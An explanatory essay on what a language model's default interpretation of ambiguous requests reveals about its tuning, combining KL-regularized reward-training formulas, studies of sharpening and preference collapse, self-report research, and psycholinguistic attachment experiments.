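# What a Language Model's Default Interpretations Reveal About Its Tuning

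## What a default interpretation is and what it might reveal

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often receive requests that can be read in more than one way. A programmer might show an assistant some code and type "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" The programmer may want a list of ideas, or may be politely asking the assistant to edit the code, just as "can you pass the salt" is usually a request for the salt. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models, uses this request as an example of wording that can get the wrong result, because Claude will sometimes only suggest changes even when the user wanted it to make them.

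In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) describe the general pattern as implicit commitment, in which a model answers one interpretation and does not mention the others. Models do this even though they can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, as Su and Cardie (2026) found in *Knowing but Not Showing*.

A request is ambiguous if its wording supports more than one meaning. Saparina and Lapata give the example "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", addressed to a film database. If the budget applies to both genres, the database query needs brackets around the genres. If it applies only to the thrillers, the query has no brackets and returns every horror film, regardless of budget.

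An underspecified request has one meaning but omits details the answer depends on. "Make this better", for example, doesn't say in what respect. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, also use "underspecified" for ambiguous wording, and the question in their title has both problems. "The championship" could name several competitions, and "richest" could mean revenue, market value or the owner's fortune. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered Leicester City, which makes some sense if "the championship" is the second tier of English football. The answer key listed Manchester City. Such questions are common even in the test sets researchers use to grade models. An automatic classifier flagged about 16% of the questions in one set and 53% in another, though it matched expert labels only about three-quarters of the time.

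A reading is one of the meanings of a request, or one way of filling in what it leaves out. A model's default interpretation is the reading it acts on most often when nothing in the context favours one. Anthropic's guide offers two blocks of text for the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. One is an instruction to implement changes by default, and the other is an instruction to hold back until the user clearly asks. Adding either block is enough to favour one reading, so Claude's response to the function request no longer shows a default.

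Models sample their text from a probability distribution, so they can respond differently to the same request on each run. The natural measure is therefore the reading share, the fraction of sampled responses that follow a given reading. If 18 of 20 fresh responses only list suggestions, that reading has a share of 0.9, with a standard error of about 0.07.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this. The study used about 2,300 advice-seeking scenarios, each with two opposed courses of action, and sampled 20 free-form replies to each scenario from 25 models. Another model sorted the replies by the action they recommended. Even where human annotators split evenly, a model's replies agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. The study told the models to commit to one action, so the figure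 leaves out the hedged replies an ordinary user might get. Still, it suggests that lopsided shares are normal for these systems, and that a share of 0.9 does not indicate an unusually strong trait.

### How developers make an assistant

A default could enter a model at any of several stages of training. The Allen Institute for AI has published the whole sequence for one family of models, along with the data, in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), so that family is a convenient example.

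In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The larger Olmo 3 model trained this way on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then briefly on long documents. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, points out that patterns over-represented in the training text become over-represented in the output. He also gave one prompt to both the base and tuned versions of a small model, Ministral 3 3B. The base version treated the instruction as text to continue, while the tuned version answered it. Base models are still trained on some assistant-like text, and the Olmo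 team deliberately included instruction data in the later part of base training.

Everything after that is tuning. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the prediction task but changes the text to requests paired with good replies. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, learned from roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human writers, according to Barolo. Newer systems often use millions of examples, some of them machine-written.

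In preference training, annotators or another model rank several replies to the same request. In the older method, a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings as a score. Direct preference optimisation, which the Olmo team used, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a reward model. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains this simplification. Developers can shape how a model answers at this stage. For the chat version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the length of the replies in the preference data to encourage concise answers.

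In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from a reward model, and the method is then called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It may also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. All the tuning of the larger Olmo 3 model took about 9 days, compared with about 47 for base training.

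Any of these stages could determine how the model interprets the function request. People who ask for suggestions on programming forums presumably get suggestions, and a base model would learn that pattern. The demonstrations might come from chats with no file to edit. Annotators might mark down an assistant that changes code unasked. A reward for passing tests would instead encourage editing.

Tuning also gives the model a persona, meaning the character it presents, with its traits and manner. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a base model has learned to simulate many characters and that tuning refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On their account, each tuning example is evidence about what sort of character would reply that way, and the model shifts towards that character in general. They are unsure how complete this account is.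 If it is roughly right, there is some reason to expect the character's traits to show in small choices that nobody trained directly, including how the model interprets a vague request.

A disposition is an underlying tendency that shapes behaviour across situations. A tuned disposition is one that tuning created or strengthened and that appears across many unrelated requests. For example, a model might tend to follow the literal wording of a request and do nothing more, whether it is writing code, planning a trip or drafting a letter. A habit of answering the word "suggest" with a list is too narrow to count.

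### From a pick to a disposition

If a model's tuning favoured trait T, and the model picks reading A by default, which expresses T, it is tempting to treat that choice as evidence that the model has T and got it from tuning.

Claude and the function request fit this pattern neatly. In October 2025 Anthropic told developers that it had trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely than earlier ones, and that customers who wanted the "above and beyond" behaviour of those earlier models might have to ask for it. In Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the company describes a later model as literal, one that "does not infer requests you didn't make". Listing suggestions is the literal response to a request for suggestions. The conclusion may well be correct here, but most of the support comes from the developer's account of the training. The pick adds little, for a reason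 that a line of probability makes plain:

odds of T after seeing A = odds of T before × P(A given T) / P(A given no T)

Suppose a model with a literal disposition would list suggestions 90% of the time. If a model without it would do so 85% of the time, because that is how such exchanges usually go in text, the ratio of the two rates is 1.06. Someone who began at even odds should then be about 51% confident that a model that lists suggestions has the disposition. If the model without the disposition would do so only 30% of the time, the ratio is 3 and confidence rises to 75%. The two cases differ only in how often the reading turns up without the trait, and a reading share from one tuned model contains no information about that rate.

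It is also hard to infer a trait from a model's interpretation. A model that leaves the code alone may be reading the request literally, being cautious, or avoiding work, and a single request isn't enough to determine which. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper on Aristotle's idea of character, states the general point: "Output-level evaluation underdetermines disposition". It proposes comparing the model with a control system that behaves the same way for a different reason, such as being prompted to.

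Sometimes a model may have had only one interpretation available. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) describes a question that could refer to either of two films, where one model has information about both and another has information about only one. The second model's interpretation then reflects a gap in its knowledge.

Comparing several models helps somewhat. *EigenBench* (2025) scored five models under each of five persona prompts and attributed 79% of the variation in scores to the prompt and 21% to the model, which it interprets as a sign of dispositions that persist across prompts. Something about the models does persist, but the 21% includes the effects of differences in pretraining text as well as in tuning. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which measures what models tend to do rather than what they can do, reports that unprompted defaults vary considerably between models,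 and that Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 have a clear bias towards red. It is hard to think of a tuning goal that would call for this bias.

### Four explanations for the same pick

Four explanations compete whenever a model favours one reading, and they predict different things:

- Corpus frequency: the reading is common in the training text, so the base model should already favour it to about the same degree, and reading shares should rise and fall with how common each reading is.
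- Sharpening: tuning makes already likely responses more likely without favouring any trait, so the tuned model should favour the same readings as the base model, only more heavily, whatever traits those readings express.
- A tuned disposition: tuning favoured a trait, so reading shares should move towards the readings that express it across many unrelated requests, including some where the base model leaned the other way.
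- An artefact of how the question was put: the format or wording produced the pick, so it should change when a tester rewords the request, reorders the options or reverses which response expresses the trait.

They can operate together. The film that a model has no information about is best seen as an extreme case of corpus frequency, because that reading is too rare in the training text for the model to produce it.

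The possibility of an artefact may seem the least interesting of the four, but it has the most striking numbers behind it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 tuned models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. They modelled each answer as

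x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the respondent's trait, b a bias towards one end of the scale whatever the item says, and ε noise. The sign k is +1 for an item such as "I worry about things" and −1 for a reversed one such as "I keep my cool". A real trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while a bias pushes both the same way. Among people, average scores on the two kinds of item correlated negatively, between −0.69 and −0.82 depending on the trait. Among models they correlated positively, between +0.61 and +0.81. Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, against 9–16% between people. Five of the models gave the same number to every item.

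So a model can be perfectly systematic without expressing the trait that the questions are about. These figures come from rating scales, and free-form requests may be less affected, but the reversal method works for them too. In the function request, a careful assistant might reply in prose without acting. Asked "Can you tell me whether this backup works?", a careful assistant would run a test, while one that merely tends to answer in prose would do so again.

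### Behaviour and self-description

With an open request, a tester can see how a model acts without revealing what they are looking for. Asking the model whether it is cautious or literal would be simpler, but tuning also shapes how a model describes itself, and may do so separately from how it acts.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested how closely models' descriptions of themselves match their behavior. He wrote 300 questionnaire items about things assistants do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and gave each one to 25 models 30 times. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary open-ended prompts. A panel of three models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated some of them. The human and model raters agreed moderately about how each system behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51,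 but the systems' self-descriptions correlated only 0.09 with the human ratings. For caution the correlation was −0.14, even though people rated that quality most consistently. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded than average. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40. Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar gap in their advice scenarios, where models that endorsed thinking before acting often recommended the impulsive option.

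Self-reports predict behaviour better under some conditions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions in a specific task, rather than their personality in general, and then gave them the task in the same conversation. Across tasks on risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please), stated intentions correlated 0.40 with behaviour, about the same as in studies of people. On a fourth task, about implicit bias, the correlation was strong but in the opposite direction, so firmer stated intentions to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped responses.

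When the questions and the task came in separate conversations, the link between answers and behaviour held for implicit bias, which the researchers think training has fixed in place, but not for sycophancy. Sycophantic behaviour was not consistent from one conversation to the next, so no questionnaire given in one conversation could have predicted it in another, and presumably neither could a default interpretation.

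The case for open requests is therefore plausible but unproven. Contreras showed that self-descriptions poorly predict open-ended behaviour, but not that a model's interpretation of an unclear request predicts its behaviour elsewhere. His behavioural ratings were also noisy, with reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A direct test would measure a model's default interpretations and its self-description, then compare how well each predicts its behaviour on new, unrelated tasks.

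## How tuning changes the odds between two readings

Corpus frequency, sharpening and a tuned disposition can all produce the same default, so telling them apart requires some idea of how much each should change a reading's share. A short formula gives this for the stages of tuning that use a reward. It describes an idealised training run, but it distinguishes between the part of a change that could come from a trait and the part that can be explained without one.

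### The optimum of reward training

If one response has the highest reward, a model tuned only to maximise reward would end up giving that response every time, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses where 51% of annotators prefer the first. Even if the reward model captures that split perfectly, training would eliminate the second response.

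Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which for now can be the base model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference training, give the standard objective. For a single request, training should maximise

average reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ base)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(tuned probability / base probability) over the tuned model's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the tuned model gives more probability to responses that the base model would rarely produce. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Increasing β keeps the tuned model closer to the base model, while the reward dominates when β is small. The effect of a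 given β depends on the scale of the rewards.

To find the optimum, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one response to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so the marginal return must be the same everywhere:

reward(y) − β × log(tuned(y) / base(y)) = the same constant for every response y

Solving for the tuned probability gives

tuned(y) = base(y) × exp(reward(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. Every response with some base probability also keeps some tuned probability, though perhaps a tiny amount, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows.

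Z is the same for every response to a request, so it cancels when one response is compared with another. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the comparison as

log(tuned(y₁) / tuned(y₂)) = log(base(y₁) / base(y₂)) + (reward(y₁) − reward(y₂)) / β

If two responses earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorted list without giving a direction, and the automatic tests accept either order. Training on those tests doesn't push the model toward ascending or descending order.

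A small difference in reward can make one response far more likely than another. GX-Chen and colleagues take a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. If two responses start with equal base probabilities, the higher-reward response ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A higher reward can also let a less likely response overtake a likelier one. In their example, the likelier response has a base log-probability of −4.05 and a reward of 0.75, while the other has a base log-probability of −5.95 and a reward of 1. They calculate that the second response should become the more likely one once β falls below about 0.13, and in their simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

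When the reward comes from human comparisons, researchers usually assume that the reward difference equals the log-odds of an annotator choosing the first response. If 70% of annotators choose it, the difference is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the model initially gives both responses equal probability, tuning with a β of 1 makes it pick the first response 70% of the time, while a β of 0.1 makes it pick that response 99.98% of the time. A fairly mild preference among annotators can therefore produce a nearly absolute default.

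### A bonus for typical text

In the formula so far, the base model's preferences carry over unchanged unless the reward favours one response. Sharpening needs something more. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest that it comes from the annotators. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so their ratings may mix the quality of a response with how ordinary it sounds. Zhang and colleagues use the base model's probability as a stand-in for ordinariness:

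reward = true utility + α × log(base probability)

They also include a noise term, but it is the same for every response to a request and cancels. Putting this reward into the optimum turns the bonus into an extra power of the base probability:

tuned(y) ∝ base(y)^γ × exp(true utility(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Among equally useful responses, those that were already likely then become more likely and the rest become less likely, regardless of their content.

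*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response with the higher probability under the base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below equal typicality to one above raised a response's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. An appendix repeats the analysis on 28,283 pairs, adjusting for correctness instead of matching on it, and gets values between 0.46 and 0.49.

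This is decent evidence that α is positive, but some of the estimate could reflect quality. Two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity or completeness, and base models may assign higher probability to clear writing. In the same appendix, five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs across four preference datasets, but that test doesn't control for quality at all.

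The 0.57 also can't go straight into the formula for γ, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token and the formula needs the log-probability of the whole response. With a β of 0.1, substituting it directly gives a γ of 6.7. But if both responses are 100 tokens long, a weight of 0.57 on the average is only 0.0057 on the total, and γ is about 1.06. Even a γ of 1.06 could matter, because the total log-probabilities of long responses can easily differ by 50, which would add nearly 3 to the log-odds. These estimates don't give a general value of γ, so the examples below use γ = 2 to keep the arithmetic simple.

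### From responses to readings

Now take a request with two readings, A and B, and suppose for the moment that the model has only one way to express each. The log-odds of A over B is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, so zero means an even split and positive numbers favour A. The formula becomes

tuned log-odds = γ × base log-odds + (reward difference) / β

where the reward difference leaves out the typicality bonus, which is already in γ. The first term is sharpened frequency. The second is the candidate for a tuned disposition.

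If the base model splits 70/30 in favour of A, its log-odds are 0.85. With γ = 2 and no reward difference, the tuned log-odds are 1.69 and the split becomes 84.5/15.5. A's share rises even though annotators did not prefer either reading, so a tester who saw only the rise might wrongly conclude that tuning had taught the model to prefer A.

For the tuned model to end at 10/90 instead, its log-odds must be −2.20. The first term still contributes 1.69, so the second has to be about −3.9. Some of the ways to reach these splits are:

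| Base share of A | γ | Second term | Tuned share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 0 | 84.5% |
| 70% | 1 | +0.85 | 84.5% |
| 70% | 2 | −3.9 | 10% |
| 70% | 1 | −3.0 | 10% |

The first two rows show identical behaviour, one produced by sharpening alone and the other by preference alone. A tester can't tell them apart from one request, even knowing both the base share and the tuned share, because those give only one equation for two unknowns. With many requests that have different base log-odds, the tester could use a regression to estimate γ and the second term together.

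The last two rows are more informative. Multiplying a positive number by a positive γ can't make it negative, so when each reading has one response, a reversal must come from the second term. But the reversal needn't reflect a strong preference in the training data. The shift from 70/30 to 10/90 is 3.04 in log-odds, which requires a total reward gap, including typicality, of 3.04 times β. About 95% of annotators would have to choose B's response over A's if β is 1, but only 58% if β is 0.1.

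Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, show this amplification in an experiment with a preference they planted themselves. They ended each response in a preference dataset with a signature, using first names that suggest a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators then voted with a built-in bias averaging about 1.0 in log-odds, which means picking the favoured kind of name about 73% of the time when responses are otherwise equal. They trained a model on these votes with direct preference optimisation, which aims at the same optimum. The model used both kinds of name equally before training, and the favoured kind 96% of the time afterwards.

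Names at the end of a response have nothing to do with its quality, but Ferrara and colleagues prove that this can't be learned from the votes. The votes are exactly the same whether an attribute really makes responses better or every annotator shares the same bias towards it. The second term has the same limitation, since it would include both a trait the developer wanted and a habit the annotators happened to share. In data from real annotators, the same researchers found that ordinary preference training made responses longer. If acting on reading A takes more words than acting on reading B, a preference for length will look like a preference for A. The second term is therefore only a candidate until it favours the same trait across requests where length, layout and other features vary independently.

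### When one reading has many wordings

The assumption of one response per reading is unrealistic, and the rule about reversals fails without it. Suppose the base model follows reading A 60% of the time, spread over six wordings at 10% each, and reading B 40% of the time, always in the same words. Suppose also that all seven responses are equally useful.

With γ = 2, training squares each response's probability and then rescales. A's six wordings each get a weight of 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 0.06. B's single wording gets 0.4² = 0.16, so B's share is 0.16 / 0.22, or about 73%. The default has flipped from A to B, although nobody preferred B's meaning, because A's probability was split among six wordings that were each less likely than B's.

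This is a derivation from the formula of Zhang and colleagues and not a published finding. It generalises easily for γ = 2:

tuned log-odds = 2 × base log-odds − log(N_A / N_B) + (reward difference) / β

N_A and N_B are the effective numbers of wordings for each reading, meaning the number of equally likely wordings that would repeat as often as the actual ones do. Ecologists call this the inverse Simpson index, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses it to measure how varied a model's answers are. In the example, the first term is 0.81 and the correction is log 6, or 1.79. The result is −0.98, which corresponds to a 27% share for A.

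The correction can hide a preference as well as create the appearance of one. If annotators had favoured A's meaning enough to contribute 1.39 to the log-odds, the tuned model would still split 60/40, like the base model. A tester would see no change and might conclude that tuning had done nothing.

Readings probably differ a lot in this respect. A model asked to "make this better" might reply with a short clarifying question, which has a few standard wordings, or with a rewritten paragraph, which could come out in thousands of ways. Sharpening could then raise the share of clarifying questions even if the model was not tuned to ask them. The size of this effect in real models is unclear. If annotators respond to a text's average typicality, as the per-token estimates assume, long responses are not penalized for their length, and the correction would be smaller than the formula gives.

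### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that the penalty itself distorts what a model learns from annotators, even without typicality bias. With β = 1, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds by the odds among annotators, so the tuned model matches the annotators only if the reference model started out even. In their example, a population prefers apples to oranges by 70 to 30, but the model expresses the preference as 90 to 10. By the formula, this would happen if the reference model already favoured apples by about 79 to 21. A perfect reward model would not prevent the distortion. Stopping training early helps only in part, because the optimum itself is distorted.

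The extreme case is called preference collapse. If the reference model gives one of two responses almost no probability, the tuned model will too, and the preference of the minority who chose it will disappear from the output. For a reading that the base model follows 0.1% of the time, the log-odds are −6.9. To make the two readings equally likely, the second term would have to be 6.9, or 13.8 if γ is 2. A reading can therefore remain absent after tuning even if annotators liked it.

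In experiments with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually gave nearly all the probability to one of two randomly generated responses, while the reward model was much less one-sided. The researchers suspected that length was responsible, since a response's probability shrinks with every added token. If so, the result is weak evidence about readings. A reading's share is the sum of the probabilities of a huge number of responses, so two readings can have similar shares even when almost any two individual responses have very different probabilities.

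Tuning need not narrow a model's choices. Skobelev and colleagues caution that whether the optimum is more concentrated than human answers depends on the reward, the reference model and the human answers chosen as the target. For example, with γ = 1, a second term of −0.85 turns a 70/30 base model into an evenly split one. This is a considerable change, and it leaves the model without a clear default.

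### What the formula leaves out

In practice the reference model has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning, as Xiao and colleagues note. That stage uses no reward and moves the share of each reading towards its share in the demonstrations. If human writers nearly always treated "can you suggest" as a request for a list, the model will learn to do the same before any annotator compares two replies. Suppose this shifts the log-odds by s, while annotators' sense of typical text still follows the base model. The final log-odds are then γ × base log-odds + s + (reward difference) / β. A comparison of the base and final models can measure only the last two terms together. Both come from tuning, so the comparison can still support a tuned origin, but it can't show which stage was responsible.

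Supervised fine-tuning can also change how concentrated a model's answers are. Skobelev and colleagues trained four small chat models on answers to three large opinion surveys and compared how often two answers to the same question matched. Before this training, three of the models' answers matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. After roughly 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level. But on the US General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B started at about the human level and rose to more than twice that level after training on only a little data. A small demonstration set could therefore produce something that looks like sharpening, even without annotators or a typicality bonus.

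The formula also describes the end point of training, but real runs stop earlier. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-level Mode Collapse In Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) found that in idealised training towards the highest average reward, the log-ratio between two outcomes changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards. On that account, the size of a shift depends partly on how long the developer kept training, so two models with the same reward and β could show different defaults. Raheja and Pochhi add that with direct preference optimisation, the penalty restrains the model only at the optimum, not on the way there.

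Some models may be unable to represent the optimal distribution exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when β is small, training tends to push such a model into a narrow set of high-scoring responses instead of the spread given by the formula. The paper's prediction is qualitative, but it means that a reading could vanish for reasons that appear in neither term of the formula.

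Developers often tune a model in several rounds, each of which can start from the result of the last. If γ is 2 in each of two rounds, and typicality in the second round follows the model that enters it, the exponents multiply to 4. A 70/30 split becomes 84.5/15.5 and then 96.7/3.3, even with no preference between the readings. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites other 2026 work in which tuned models, asked for a random draw, collapsed to one answer, and the collapse widened at every stage of tuning. According to research that Skobelev and colleagues review, however, some model families lose most of their variety in supervised fine-tuning and others in direct preference optimisation, so an estimate of γ from one family can't be assumed to apply to another.

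## Sentence-interpretation experiments with people and language models

The formulas for tuning take the share of each reading as known. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have spent decades working out how to measure that share. They have also had their own argument about frequency and disposition, over whether people's default readings come from the language they have encountered before or from a bias in how they read.

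Much of this work uses two kinds of ambiguous sentence. In "Anna saw the child with a telescope", the phrase "with a telescope" can attach to the verb, so that Anna used the telescope, or to the noun "child", so that the child had it. In "The journalist interviewed the daughter of the colonel who had had the accident", the relative clause "who had had the accident" can describe the daughter or the colonel. Linguists call the daughter reading high attachment, because "daughter" sits higher in a tree diagram of the phrase, and the colonel reading low attachment.

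### How to find a preferred reading

The simplest method is a forced choice after the sentence. Participants answer "Who had the telescope?" or fill in the blank in "The ___ had the accident". Their answers show their final reading, which may differ from their first.

In sentence completion, participants finish a fragment such as "The journalist interviewed the daughters of the colonel who". If they continue with "were", they have attached the clause to the daughters. The tester never mentions either reading and so can't suggest one.

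Reading times can reveal a reader's preferred interpretation before the reader has time to revise it. In self-paced reading, participants press a key to reveal each word while a computer times them. In "the daughters of the colonel who was injured", the singular "was" means that "who" refers to the colonel. Readers who had taken "who" to refer to the daughters should slow down at "was" or just after it.

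In priming experiments, researchers expose people to one interpretation and then test whether they favour it afterwards. People who have read "The man accepted the post in the accountancy firm" are more likely to respond to the word "post" with a word about jobs than with one about mail. This measures how easily a preference changes, while the control group, which saw no such sentence, shows the default.

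### Rules, cues or exposure

In the late 1970s Lyn Frazier proposed that readers follow fixed strategies. The best known is minimal attachment, choosing the structure that adds the fewest nodes to the syntax tree. On Frazier's analysis, this favours the reading in which Anna has the telescope. An older proposal was that people attach a phrase to whatever comes just before it, which would mean the child has the telescope.

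MacDonald, Pearlmutter and Seidenberg (1994), in *The Lexical Nature of Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*, argued that structural ambiguities come from the words themselves, and that people resolve them without separate strategies, using the same mechanism that picks a meaning for an ambiguous word. Seidenberg and MacDonald (1999), in *A Probabilistic Constraints Approach to Language Acquisition and Processing*, extended this into a general view in which people combine many probabilistic cues. For example, "believed" usually comes before a whole clause, so people find "Amanda believed the senator was lying" fairly easy to read. They have more trouble with the same structure after "understood", which more often takes a simple object. Reading experiments on phrases like "with a telescope" also favour cues over rules. Ferstl found that how easily people read a sentence depended on the bias of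 that particular sentence, not its syntactic structure.

Don Mitchell, Fernando Cuetos and their colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that people keep a tally of how each kind of ambiguity has turned out and prefer the most common outcome. Psycholinguists call this the tuning hypothesis, but "exposure hypothesis" is clearer here, because the closest counterpart in a language model is pretraining rather than tuning. They originally proposed it to explain why Spanish speakers tend to attach the clause about the accident to the daughter while English speakers tend to attach it to the colonel, a difference that a universal strategy can't easily produce. In a small count of real text, Cuetos and colleagues found that such clauses attached to the first noun, like "daughter", 60% of the time in Spanish and 38% in English.

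### A mismatch between preference and frequency

Gibson and Schütze (1999), in *Disambiguation Preferences in Noun Phrase Conjunction Do Not Mirror Corpus Frequency*, reported a case where people preferred the rarer reading, which should never happen if exposure explains preferences. Their sentences had three nouns to which a later phrase could attach, as in "The talkshow host told a joke about a man with an umbrella and one…". If the sentence continues "about a woman with a dog", "one" is a second joke (high attachment), and if it continues "with a dog", "one" is a second man (middle attachment).

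In two collections of English text, each about a million words long, attachment to the middle noun was more common than attachment to the first noun, by 195 cases to 122. Yet 32 people in a self-paced reading experiment read sentences with attachment to the first noun faster. Gibson and Schütze concluded that some factor favours the first noun when people read but not when they write. If so, readers have a preference that frequency doesn't explain.

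Gibson later helped to overturn this conclusion in *Disambiguation preferences and corpus frequencies in noun phrase conjunction* (Desmet and Gibson, 2003). The researchers suspected that the word "one" mattered, because people tend to link a pronoun to the first thing mentioned. Nearly all the sentences in the original counts had no such pronoun. In sentences with three nouns the phrase could attach to, "one" or "ones" appeared only twice in the two collections, so they counted the more common sentences with two nouns. Low attachments outnumbered high ones by 2,544 to 1,196 overall, but high attachments outnumbered low ones by 30 to 7 when the attached phrase contained "one".

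The researchers then gave 48 people sentences in matching versions, with either "one" or a full phrase such as "a baseball team from the city". The pronoun "one" caused the preference for high attachment, and an eye-tracking experiment extended the result to Dutch. When the researchers compared sentences of the same kind, the mismatch disappeared.

Dutch readers prefer to attach a relative clause to the first of two nouns (high attachment), but Mitchell and Brysbaert counted 469 low attachments and 206 high ones in newspapers and magazines. A later analysis showed that the reading experiments had mostly used a person as the first noun. High attachment was more common in published sentences whose first noun was a person.

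The exposure hypothesis survived both challenges, but its defence is open to doubt because of what researchers call the grain-size problem. They can count all attachments, only those with a certain pronoun, or only those with the exact words of the test sentence, and each count may favour a different reading. If they choose the category after seeing the result, a match between frequency and preference isn't strong evidence. Very narrow categories also have too few examples. Gibson and Schütze mention one that had only about 10 cases in two million words.

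Very broad counts and counts based only on words also fail. In Spanish, readers prefer the first of two nouns, but when another noun comes before those two, they prefer the last of the three. The words in the original pair haven't changed, so word counts alone can't explain the switch.

Even if readers' preferences perfectly matched the frequencies in text, the cause would be unclear, because people write the text they learn from. If readers find it natural to link "one" to the first noun, writers presumably do too, and that bias would produce both the preference and the frequency. This is less of a problem for a base model, which mostly learns from text that others wrote. Grain size, or how closely the counted text must resemble the request, still matters. A tester might count forum posts, find that most people who ask for suggestions want edits, and conclude that a model that lists ideas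 must have a disposition to do so. But among people who use the exact wording of the test request in the same context, most might want ideas. The base model's response to that request is a better comparison than a count of loosely similar posts.

### The same sentence with two different questions

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) ran 12 psycholinguistic experiments on an early version of ChatGPT and on Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They gave each item to each model 1,000 times. ChatGPT showed the human pattern in 10 experiments and Vicuna in 7.

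One experiment tested whether ChatGPT and Vicuna attach a prepositional phrase to the verb or to the noun, using 32 sets of sentences such as "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with a rifle not long after sunset." The models answered one of two questions: "Did the hunter use a rifle?" or "Did the dangerous poacher have a rifle?" A yes to the first counted as attachment to the verb, and a yes to the second as attachment to the noun. Overall, ChatGPT attached the phrase to the verb 94% of the time, which looks like a strong preference, and Vicuna did so 63% of the time, which looks like a mild one.

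The two questions produced quite different results. ChatGPT's noun attachments rose from 3% with the question about the hunter to 9% with the question about the poacher, while Vicuna's rose from 3% to 72%. Vicuna therefore chose the verb 97% of the time with the first question and 28% with the second, and the 63% average describes neither result. A tester who had used only one question would have reported that Vicuna had a strong and stable preference for the verb or for the noun, depending on the question.

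Vicuna may have tended to say yes. The correction for biased questionnaire answers in Meyer and colleagues' personality study suggests a rough way to check. Suppose the log-odds of a yes are b + p for the hunter question and b − p for the poacher question, where b is the bias towards yes and p is the preference for the verb. For Vicuna, b is about 2.2 and p is about 1.3, so without the bias it would choose the verb about 78% of the time. For ChatGPT, b is about 0.6 and p is about 2.9, so it would choose the verb about 95% of the time.

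With two unknowns and two data points, this calculation will always fit, so it can't show that a yes bias is the right explanation. The questions also aren't true opposites, because a poacher may well have a rifle even if the hunter used one. Cai and colleagues suggest the models may have kept both readings available. Either way, the experiment gives much stronger evidence of a preference for the verb in ChatGPT than in Vicuna.

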